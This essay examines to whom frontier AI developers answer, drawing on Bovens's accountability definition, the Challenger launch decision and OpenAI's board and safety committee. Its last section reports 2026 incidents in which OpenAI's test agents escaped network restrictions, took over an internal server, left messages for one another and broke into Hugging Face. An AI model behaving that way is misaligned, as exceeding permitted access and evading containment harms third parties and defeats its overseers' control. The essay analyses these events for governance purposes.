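# To whom frontier AI developers answer: internal hierarchies, regulators, courts, legislatures, professional peers and the public

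## What it means for an AI developer to answer to someone

Accountability is a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another, who can question the explanation, judge it and impose consequences. Scholars of public administration developed the idea to describe how government departments and officials answer to ministers, courts, auditors and voters. It now also applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies decide when a model is safe enough to release, and a mistake could harm people outside the company. A developer may have to explain such a decision to its own board, a regulator, a court, a legislature, other experts or the public. These audiences differ in how much they know and what they can do about an unsatisfactory answer.

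The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the European Union, Mark Bovens traces it to 1085, when William I required the property holders of England to give a count of what they owned, which royal agents recorded in the Domesday Books. In modern usage, those in power account to citizens rather than the other way round, but the word has also become vague. Politicians and scholars use it to mean transparency, fairness, efficiency or good government in general, and in that broad sense it is very hard to establish whether an organisation is accountable.

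### Bovens's definition

Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht University, therefore proposed a narrow definition of accountability that an observer can check against the facts. It has seven elements: (1) an *actor*, who gives an account, has a relationship with a *forum*, which receives it; the actor is (2) obliged (3) to explain and justify (4) its own conduct; the forum can (5) ask questions and (6) pass judgement; and (7) the actor may face consequences. Either party may be a person or an organisation, and Bovens's examples of forums include a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court and an audit office. A relationship that lacks any of these elements may still be valuable as openness or consultation, but it is not accountability in this sense.

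An account passes through three stages. In the informing stage, the actor reports what it did and what resulted, and after a failure it usually gives its reasons too. In the debating stage, the forum questions the actor and can dispute both the information and the conduct. In the judging stage, the forum approves or condemns the conduct, and a penalty often follows. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) finds all three stages in Clause 61 of Magna Carta. The barons of England were to elect twenty-five of their number as a forum, and any four of them could take a complaint to the king and claim redress, backed by the threat of military force.

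Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require the possibility of a sanction, because without it the actor is only supplying information and can ignore the conclusions of the body it answers to. The sanction doesn't have to be imposed, so a parliament that questions a minister and ends up satisfied has still held the minister to account. Kun applies the same requirement to AI.

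Bovens prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries often obtain redress without the power to formally punish anyone, and because many forums reward good conduct as well as penalising bad. A consequence may be a fine, a criminal penalty or a ruined reputation, which the former European commissioner Edith Cresson suffered after allegations of nepotism. The forum does not have to impose the consequence itself. For example, an audit office exposes waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

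Bovens also counts a veto as a consequence, because a forum that blocks or amends a decision changes what the actor can do, even though it punishes nobody. Accountability in his sense normally looks back, with the actor explaining after the fact. A veto requires the explanation before the decision takes effect, which matters a great deal when the decision can't be undone. Bovens gives the example of the Danish parliament's committee on European affairs. Ministers may have to justify their positions to such a committee before they leave for negotiations in Brussels, and change them if they fail to convince it. An AI developer that needed approval before releasing a model would be in much the same position.

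Many forums have less power than that. *Answerability* is the duty to explain decisions and take questions, whether or not the forum can block a decision. *Veto power* is a forum's power to block or reverse one. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to AI companies. They want developers to record who took each important decision, but they call the name "decoration" if the record can change nothing. A record on its own, they add, provides only answerability.

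### A safety report addressed to nobody

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as common practice for developers to publish the results of pre-release tests in a "model card" or "system card", along with basic details of how they trained the model and what its limitations are. If a company voluntarily posts such a card on its website, addressed to no one in particular, has it given an account?

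A company that voluntarily publishes a report on one of its decisions has informed people, and may well have explained and justified the decision. This could still count as accountability even though it was voluntary, since Bovens accepts informal and even self-imposed obligations, such as voluntary audits. But he requires an explanation to be directed at a specific forum rather than "given at random", and the report has no such forum. Readers can send in questions, but the company doesn't have to reply. They can also condemn the report, and bad publicity may hurt the company, but that informal consequence would not follow from an identifiable judgement. The company also chose what to include, and Bovens rules out an actor who is "at liberty to provide any account whatsoever". On his terms, the report is transparency rather than accountability, although a forum could later make good use of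 it.

A reader also needs a standard to judge the report against. The obvious one is the developer's *safety framework*, its published statement of how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models, but the developer writes that too. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of these frameworks and asked whether the developer's own changelog or announcement would tell a reader what had changed. The developers' accounts failed to identify 64 per cent of the material changes under a strict test that did not count vague mentions, and 30 per cent under a lenient one. Three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment, and weakenings went unannounced more often than strengthenings (70 against 52 per cent). A language model did the first round of coding and Zhu reviewed only part of it row by row, so the exact rates deserve some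 caution.

Law can make the same documents part of how a developer accounts for its conduct. Zhu reports that signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send each framework update to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, and that California requires large developers to publish a justification within thirty days of a material change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that the Californian statute makes developers liable for breaking their own published commitments. Together, these rules add a named recipient, a duty and a possible penalty, all of which the voluntary report lacked.

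### Inside or outside, close or loose

Bovens's definition distinguishes accountability from related concepts. To distinguish kinds of accountability, many scholars still start from an older typology, which Romzek and Dubnick (1987) developed in *Accountability in the Public Sector*, a study of NASA and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They treated accountability as how a public agency manages the expectations that others have of it. Their typology classifies accountability by where control over the agency comes from and how tight it is. *Accountability in transgovernmental networks* (van Osch, 2022) explains that a forum with close control can determine the range and depth of what the actor does, which takes frequent contact and monitoring. Under loose control, the actor keeps wide discretion.

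| | Control from inside the organisation | Control from outside the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Close control | Bureaucratic: subordinates follow the directives of their superiors | Legal: the agency complies with rules that an outsider sets |
| Loose control | Professional: experts use their own judgement, within the standards of their field | Political: the agency responds to constituents, such as elected officials and the public |

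*Accountability*, Imperial's lecture notes on public administration, links each of four types of accountability to a relationship. Bureaucratic accountability rests on the relationship between superior and subordinate, professional accountability on that between layperson and expert, political accountability on that between constituent and representative, and legal accountability on that between principal and agent, meaning someone who delegates a task and someone who carries it out. Each relationship comes with its own standard of good conduct, and these standards can conflict. For example, an engineer who resists an order on technical grounds may be behaving well as a professional but badly as a subordinate.

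One organisation can be answerable in all four ways at once. More often, as Romzek later observed in a passage van Osch quotes, one or two types dominate and the others are almost dormant. The "legal" type includes audits and other close control by an outside rule-maker, as well as the courts.

### Five forums

Bovens distinguishes at least five kinds of accountability by the forum that receives the account. *Political* accountability means answering to elected representatives, parties and voters, with the media as an informal forum. Voters delegate power to a parliament, parliament to ministers, and ministers to civil servants, and each recipient answers to whoever delegated the power. *Legal* accountability means answering to courts. Bovens considers it the least ambiguous kind, because judges apply detailed standards from statute and precedent.

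*Administrative* accountability means answering to auditors, inspectors, ombudsmen and supervisory authorities. These outside bodies examine an agency regularly, but most have few powers to enforce their findings and rely on the minister or parliament they report to. *Professional* accountability is owed to expert peers. Professional bodies for doctors or engineers set binding codes for their members and enforce them through peer review and disciplinary tribunals. *Social* accountability, towards the public, interest groups and clients, is mostly voluntary. Bovens leaves open how much of it counts as accountability, since such groups often cannot pass judgement or impose a sanction.

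His list splits what Romzek and Dubnick call legal accountability into accountability to courts and accountability to administrative bodies. It also leaves out superiors within the organisation, who came first in an earlier version of the list in *Public Accountability* (Bovens 2005). There he wrote that answering to one's superiors is strictly speaking not yet "public" accountability, because outsiders usually cannot see it, but that all the external forms depend on it. Adding it back under Romzek and Dubnick's term, "bureaucratic" accountability, makes six kinds in all.

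### From public agencies to private companies

Both schemes describe public bodies, and in 2005 Bovens explicitly set aside, for the most part, the managers of purely private entities. Several of the terms apply differently to a company. "Bureaucratic" accountability means answering to superiors within one's own organisation. In an AI company, these are the managers, the chief executive and, above them, the board of directors. Answering to a government regulator is administrative rather than bureaucratic accountability, because the regulator is outside the company.

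External control also tends to be looser for a company than for a public agency. A legislature creates an agency, gives it its tasks and funds it, whereas a company chooses its own aims and may do whatever the law does not forbid. Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that at most AI laboratories an outsider who checks a decision can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. In Romzek and Dubnick's terms, that is loose control, however expert the outsider, while a government that can order a model off the market exercises close control.

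Lindberg (2009), in *Accountability*, describes the classic idea of accountability as one about transferred power. Citizens who hand decisions to a government need a way to call it to account and, in the end, to remove it. The largest difference with an AI company is that citizens have not handed it any decisions. Its executives get their authority from the board, and voters cannot dismiss them, but they can elect legislators, who can pass laws that bind the company and summon its executives to testify. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a longer chain, in which society relies on governments, governments on laboratories, and users on developers, though relying on a company's caution is different from authorising it to decide.

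Companies can still be held accountable even though the public has not delegated anything to them. Bovens points out that courts and professional associations have not delegated anything to the people they judge either. But anyone who wants a developer to answer to the public needs a reason other than delegation, such as that the public would bear the harm.

Professional and social accountability are weak in the AI industry. AI researchers have expert peers, but no body can bar them from the profession, as medicine can bar doctors through its licences and disciplinary tribunals. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025) finds no established relationship through which the people affected by machine-learning research could question its researchers as a community or impose consequences on them.

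Bovens found two problems in public bodies that also occur in companies. The first, *many eyes*, arises when an actor answers to several forums, each with its own criteria, and can satisfy one while failing another. Romzek (2015), in *Living Accountability*, recalls a city administrator who received a professional award at a luncheon and had lost the job by the end of that evening's city commission meeting. The second, *many hands*, arises when so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell whom to hold to account. At an AI developer, one team trains a model, another tests it, another builds the safeguards and somebody else approves the launch. *Follow the Norm* (2026) lists many hands among the barriers to accountability in AI. Bovens describes four ways for a forum to assign responsibility: it can treat the organisation as a single actor, as courts often do, or hold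 the person at the top responsible for everything, every member responsible for the whole, or each individual responsible for their own part. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer a named owner for every consequential decision, with a record of who objected beforehand.

### The questions to ask of each case

*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, values Bovens's definition because it forces a writer to specify to whom an actor is accountable, on what grounds, against what standards and with what consequences. With the identity of the actor and the competence of the forum added, that makes six questions for any occasion on which a developer gives an account or declines to:

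1. Who owes the account: the company, its chief executive, or a particular employee?
2. To whom?
3. On what obligation: a law, a contract, the chain of command, or the developer's own promise?
4. By what standard does the forum judge?
5. What consequence can follow, and does it include stopping the decision?
6. Did the forum have the knowledge to judge, and the entitlement?

Knowledge and entitlement do not always go together. A court has a recognised right to pass judgement but may be unable to follow the technical evidence. Van Osch notes this weakness in any forum facing a highly specialised actor. An engineer at a rival company may follow the evidence perfectly but have no right to demand an explanation. Entitlement is broader than *legal standing*, the rule on who may bring a case before a court, and theorists disagree about where entitlement comes from.

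The sixth question is hardest to answer for a *catastrophic-risk claim*, a claim that an AI system could or could not cause mass death or comparable damage. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing (the search for ways safety methods fail) at Anthropic, has put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten per cent. A developer that tests a model for dangerous capabilities and then releases it is claiming that at least that model could not cause such harm.

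A forum that must judge a catastrophic-risk claim has no equivalent of the wreckage examined after a plane crash, because the harm has not happened. Bovens notes a distinction between accountability for a product and accountability for a procedure, and here the forum must rely mostly on procedure. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have reviewers ask whether the developer disclosed its evidence, stated its uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. A forum can check all of that without predicting the future, but the checks cannot establish that the developer was right. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a review can finish on time and still be wrong.

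The evidence is also technical. Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do, are hard to convert into a level of risk. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), this is because research into how an AI system might cause a catastrophe is at an early stage and benchmarks often miss important capabilities. Developers hold most of this evidence, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that an information gap can arise when companies study the effects of their own technology. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes a good reason for some of the secrecy, which is that criminals could use published details to break a model's safeguards. In the extreme case, according to *The Closing Window*, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before government officials knew it existed.

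A developer can hold the evidence without understanding it. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got round network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. If a forum had asked OpenAI about the traffic in June, it might have received an honest but badly wrong answer.

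## The Challenger launch decision of 1986

When NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, it also held evidence that it had not understood. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, traced the loss to a leaking seal in one of the two booster rockets. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) also sets out, hour by hour, who warned whom about that seal the night before the launch. Romzek and Dubnick devised their four types of accountability to explain how NASA came to launch despite these warnings.

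### The seals and the cold

Each booster consisted of stacked steel cases, with two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealing each joint, the second as a backup for the first. When the rocket ignited, the pressure bent the joint and opened a gap within about six-tenths of a second, and the rubber had to spring outwards fast enough to keep the gap sealed. Cold rubber springs back slowly, as engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, measured in 1985. At 100°F (38°C) a ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test.

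The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings, but it did so on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, and on many later ones. In December 1982, after tests showed that the second ring could stop working once the joint bent, NASA reclassified the joint as a part without a backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. On the coldest launch before Challenger's, in January 1985, the rings were at 53°F (12°C) and hot gas got past the first ring in four joints. That July, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, warned the company's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, that a failure could kill people.

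In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, imposed a "launch constraint" because of the problem. This formally barred flights until someone had either fixed the problem or shown why it would not recur. Mulloy then waived the constraint for six launches in a row. According to the Rogers Commission, the officials above Marshall apparently knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers.

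### The eve of the launch

NASA approved each launch through a chain of reviews. Thiokol certified its boosters to the project managers at Marshall. Those managers answered to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager in Houston, who answered to Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters. On the afternoon of 27 January, the forecast temperature for the launch site fell to the low twenties Fahrenheit, around −5°C. Thiokol's engineers in Utah met at about 2.30 p.m. Eastern time, and a first conference call with Marshall followed at 5.45.

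The main call began at about 8.45 p.m. and linked Utah, Marshall and the launch site in Florida. Lund presented the engineers' conclusion that NASA should not launch with the rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. Someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he could not. Someone else pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that under it the shuttle might not fly until April.

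At about 10.30 Thiokol's staff left the call for a private discussion, which they expected to take five minutes but took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued again for delay, Boisjoly using photographs of the soot and Thompson a sketch of the joint. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers made the decision themselves. At about 11 p.m. one of them, Joe Kilminster, told NASA that the evidence was inconclusive and that Thiokol recommended launching. Marshall's shuttle manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

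Half an hour later Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich. They discussed the ships that would recover the boosters from the sea but did not mention the seals. Mulloy later testified that the seals were a matter for his own level, which had resolved it. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director all told the Rogers Commission that they had not known about Thiokol's objections. Challenger lifted off at 11.38 the next morning. The air was 36°F (2°C), 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch, and the Rogers Commission estimated that the coldest part of the failed joint was about 28°F (−2°C).

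Hardy's promise not to launch against the contractor's advice gave Thiokol something close to a veto, but the company's managers could give it up without the engineers' consent. Boisjoly accepted this, testifying that managers had a right to hear an engineer and then decide for themselves, and that he had had his say. In the terms of the previous section, the managers were entitled to judge the risk, though it was the engineers who had the knowledge to do so.

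The standard of proof also changed during the evening. At earlier reviews Thiokol had to show that its boosters were ready to fly. Lund testified that this time the company was trying to prove that they would fail, and it couldn't. Under the usual standard, the engineers' data would have been enough to win the argument. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, noted that requiring proof of failure was unreasonable. Five of the six joints of this type held during the flight, so a proof that all of them would fail would have been wrong. The next morning Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe launch with so much ice on the pad. The commission called Rockwell's advice ambiguous but criticised NASA for apparently asking a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe instead of proving that it was safe.

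### A thousandfold disagreement

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman recorded how likely people at NASA and its contractors had thought a disaster to be. Their estimates ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. The same claim about risk could have been put to superiors or to professional peers, and the estimates of these two groups differed by a factor of a thousand.

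Flight records supported the higher estimates. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that special care might bring it slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no people and that on a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions in all and lost two shuttles, a rate much nearer to the engineers' estimate than to management's.

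Engineers also disagreed among themselves. For the shuttle's main engines alone, engineers at Marshall estimated the chance of failure at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant put it at 1 or 2 in 100. The most optimistic estimate, 1 in 10,000, came from engineers at Rocketdyne, the company that made the engines. Feynman gathered some of these figures in informal interviews, not through a survey.

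He offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to the government to secure funds, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, in which case they had barely communicated with their own engineers. The first would be a failure of political accountability, because NASA would have misled its funders, and the second would be a failure inside the hierarchy.

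### Professional judgement displaced

Romzek and Dubnick thought the Rogers Commission had focused too narrowly on technical and managerial failings. In their view, the accident came partly from NASA's efforts to satisfy the many legitimate demands that a public agency faces. NASA had relied largely on professional accountability during the 1960s. By the 1980s it was putting more effort into political and bureaucratic accountability, which they argued distracted it from the professional standards that had been its strength.

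Some of the commission's evidence fits this argument well. When NASA chose a booster contractor in 1973, its evaluators ranked Thiokol last of four on design, development and verification, but Thiokol was the cheapest and won. Mason's remark about hats was in effect an instruction to answer to a different standard. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice to accommodate a major customer.

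Other evidence fits less well, because the chain of command failed to carry bad news upwards. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, testified that he would have objected to the launch if he had known how many of Thiokol's engineers opposed it, and the launch director said that he would have stopped it. Both men had good reason to say this after seven people had died. But if they were right, NASA needed its hierarchy to work better. The Rogers Commission roughly agreed, and recommended giving the programme manager more authority over the shuttle projects, whose information and budgets had often bypassed him.

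Romzek and Dubnick warned that the reforms after the accident continued NASA's move away from professional accountability and were as likely to worsen the agency's difficulties as to improve its performance. A stronger hierarchy might pass on an engineer's warning more reliably, but it would still leave the judgement to the engineer's superiors.

### Damage that became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the same decision for about ten years and explained it differently. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 1996) rejects the widely accepted story that managers under pressure knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. On her account, people at NASA and Thiokol, including engineers, followed their usual procedures and, in doing so, gradually came to accept damaged seals. She called this the *normalisation of deviance*. Each time a seal came back damaged, the engineers analysed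 it and found reasons why the shuttle could still fly. This widened the range of damage that counted as acceptable, through steps that did not individually look reckless to the people taking them.

The Rogers Commission documented many such steps. In 1984 NASA accepted some erosion of the rings because Thiokol had calculated that it could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed in a laboratory test. In April 1985 a ring in another type of joint, at the booster's nozzle, lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. NASA blamed the procedure for checking the seals, changed it and kept flying. Feynman objected to a similar argument, that a ring eroded a third of the way to failure had "a safety factor of three". If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, he wrote, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have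 cracked.

The loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 gave Vaughan's account some support. A piece of insulating foam had struck the shuttle's wing. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights, and NASA had grown used to it, much as it had to the eroded rings. The investigators adopted Vaughan's phrase, and *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) traces how the theory reached policy-makers. The second loss is also consistent with Romzek and Dubnick's doubts about the reforms, so it doesn't settle which account is right. *Managerial Values and Accountability Pressures* (Schwartz and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2004) reports that Vaughan had already found signs in 1996 that the accountability arrangements adopted after Challenger were deteriorating.

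### Whether to trust the engineers

Both accounts look beyond individual wrongdoing and give some weight to pressure to keep flying, but they differ on whether professional judgement was sound. Romzek and Dubnick's account implies that NASA had reliable experts and should have let them decide. In Vaughan's account, the experts had themselves grown used to the danger, so giving them the decision would have removed less of the risk. A forum judging an AI developer's claim about catastrophic risk would draw opposite lessons from the two accounts about how far to rely on the developer's own researchers.

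The engineers' record of dissent favours Romzek and Dubnick, because it shows that the dissenters had not come to see the damage as normal. In 1977 Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called it unacceptable to leave the joint's design unchanged. His branch chief sent two more memos of protest, and the commission found no reply. By late 1985 Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager with a background in hydraulics, believed that the company should ship no more boosters until it had fixed the seals. Boisjoly testified that nobody in the room in Utah, engineer or manager, had spoken in favour of launching before the managers took over.

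But experts were on both sides. Hardy testified that he discussed the data with several of his technical advisers at Marshall during Thiokol's private discussion, and that none of them disagreed with his reading. Some of the dissenters had earlier helped play the problem down. In December 1985 Allan McDonald, Thiokol's booster project director, asked NASA to close its file on the eroding rings, although nobody had fixed them. Seven weeks later he was at the launch site arguing for a delay, and he said he would not want to defend the launch before a board of inquiry. The request does not clearly support Vaughan, however, because it is an example of bureaucratic accountability. When the commission asked the engineer who had drafted the case for closure why he had done so, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it."

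The strongest evidence for Vaughan's account is the temperature limit the engineers proposed. They chose 53°F because a shuttle had flown at that temperature and returned, even though that flight had shown the worst soot damage they had seen. Nobody at NASA or Thiokol had compared the damaged flights with the undamaged ones by temperature. The Rogers Commission did so afterwards and found damage on three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below. The engineers' limit would have prevented the launch on 28 January but allowed launches between 53°F and 63°F, a range in which every previous flight had come back with damaged seals.

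Romzek and Dubnick therefore explain the final evening better, while Vaughan better explains the years before it. Deferring to the engineers would have saved Challenger's crew that day, but making the shuttle safe also required someone who did not share their assumptions, and even that might not have been enough. In 1980 a NASA-appointed committee reviewing the shuttle questioned whether the second ring was a real backup and asked for full-scale tests of the joint. The booster programme replied that its existing and planned tests were sufficient, and the committee passed the booster as satisfactory.

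## OpenAI's board and its internal chain of command

In an AI company, as at NASA, the superiors of the person who raises a warning are usually the first to judge it. At OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, the chain of command runs from researchers through their managers and the chief executive, Sam Altman, to the board of directors. The board is unusual because it belongs to a nonprofit. OpenAI began as a charity in 2015, and when it added a profit-making arm in 2019 to raise money, the nonprofit's board kept control. Its directors had a duty to OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity, and they could put that mission ahead of investors' returns.

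### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman. They publicly accused him of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman as the board's chairman, and he resigned from the company within hours. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes before the public did.

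By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take those jobs unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the dismissal. Late on 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

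The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman as chief executive, but it could not run the company without the staff. They had financial as well as personal reasons to want him back, since a planned deal would have let them sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors did not explain their decision in any detail at the time, which gave the staff little reason to side with them.

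The board had also struggled to get information. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had misinformed them about the company's safety processes. WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion after a breakdown of trust, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. The episode is therefore only indirect evidence of how a board would fare if it tried to stop a dangerous model, though the same staff and investors could resist that too.

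### A committee that can halt a release

In May 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee of the board. It could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its four founding members, so he would have helped judge decisions he was responsible for. That September Altman left the committee, and Fortune (2024) reported that it had gained authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the only director to keep a seat through the 2023 crisis; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

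In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and took a stake of about 26 per cent. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had spent a year reviewing the plan. Elon Musk, a co-founder, was fighting it in court. The attorneys general let it go ahead in return for commitments. The main one, according to Fortune (2025), was that decisions about safety and security must come before financial considerations. Kolter would sit on the foundation's board but not the company's, though he could attend all the company's board meetings and see the safety information it receives.

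According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the restructuring, the foundation can also halt the release of a model and has the sole right to appoint the company's directors, though it shares the right to dismiss them. The committee already held most of its authority before these commitments, as Kolter acknowledged, but OpenAI has now made them to two public officials who supervise charities and can take charities to court.

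In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced the appointment of the committee's newest member, Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) until 2021. He also advises CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, but now takes no part there in any model evaluations or in anything to do with OpenAI. If the four members from 2024 all remain, the committee has five. Christiano and Kolter can follow the technical evidence in detail, but neither has a vote on the company's board. The other three are also directors of the company they oversee, as Fortune noted in 2025.

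The public does not know whether the committee has ever stopped a release. Kolter declined to say in November 2025, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings, and when OpenAI announced its 2026 pauses, it did not say that the committee had ordered them. An unused veto can still have an effect, because executives may hold back a model they expect the committee to reject, but outsiders cannot tell whether this is happening or the committee simply approves everything.

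Most decisions reach the board's committee only after others have made them. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes the first judgement and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the committee oversees the result. The leadership can therefore overrule its experts, as Thiokol's managers did the night before the Challenger launch. Unlike Thiokol, OpenAI has a committee above its managers that could reverse their decision, if it hears of the disagreement.

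Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, described a different arrangement in 2023: a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors, eventually a majority. Christiano was one of the first trustees. The trust is more independent than OpenAI's committee but has less direct power, since it cannot halt a model and can only elect directors who might. A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's board had stronger formal rights in 2023 than the trust does, and it still had to back down within five days.

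### The warnings of May to July 2026

An oversight body cannot use a veto or a board seat to address a problem it does not hear about. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, began in a test of how well OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of the agents' usual safeguards for the test. A technical report by OpenAI gives the dates of the warnings that preceded the intrusion.

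| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew and did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet from a training environment meant to block it | An OpenAI team noticed some of this at around the same time |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's internal network during a security test | An alert went off; on-call staff linked it to the test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal server they had taken control of | Responders discovered the takeover and shut the server down |
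| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI had restarted its security tests on 7 July and did not detect the breach |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the intrusion; OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | A new alert went off, and about five and a half hours later responders began stopping the tests |
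| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected the two incidents, told Hugging Face and then the public |

OpenAI began stopping the tests 22 days after the alert of 27 June. When responders found the compromised server on 5 July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not realise that the agents had been using it to leave messages for one another, or why that mattered. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

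At NASA, too, a warning had failed to move up the chain of command. But Thiokol's engineers had recognised the danger and lost the argument, whereas OpenAI's staff saw parts of the problem without recognising the whole. Giving OpenAI's experts more authority would not have been enough, because the people on call were already able to recommend a stop.

People in OpenAI's chain of command acted faster once they understood what had happened. Teams across the company reported regularly to executives. By 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident, the company was regularly briefing the Safety and Security Committee, which also oversaw the review that followed. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible for the incident.

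OpenAI had also shown that it could stop work over a failure its staff did recognise. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published the day before the disclosure, describes how the company paused employees' access to another model after the model failed in ways its tests had not anticipated. OpenAI restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring.

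### Pauses and halt orders

On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, its next major model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development at that level, even for a model the company never plans to release. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the latest models the company intended to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold.

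The August announcement also set a rule for alerts. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff would therefore need a reason to let a test run, whereas the 27 June test continued because they saw no need to stop it.

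OpenAI's monitoring caught another escape on 20 September, when an agent in training got round the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's account, as reported in the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. If the 30-minute rule covered this alert, the staff far exceeded the limit. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

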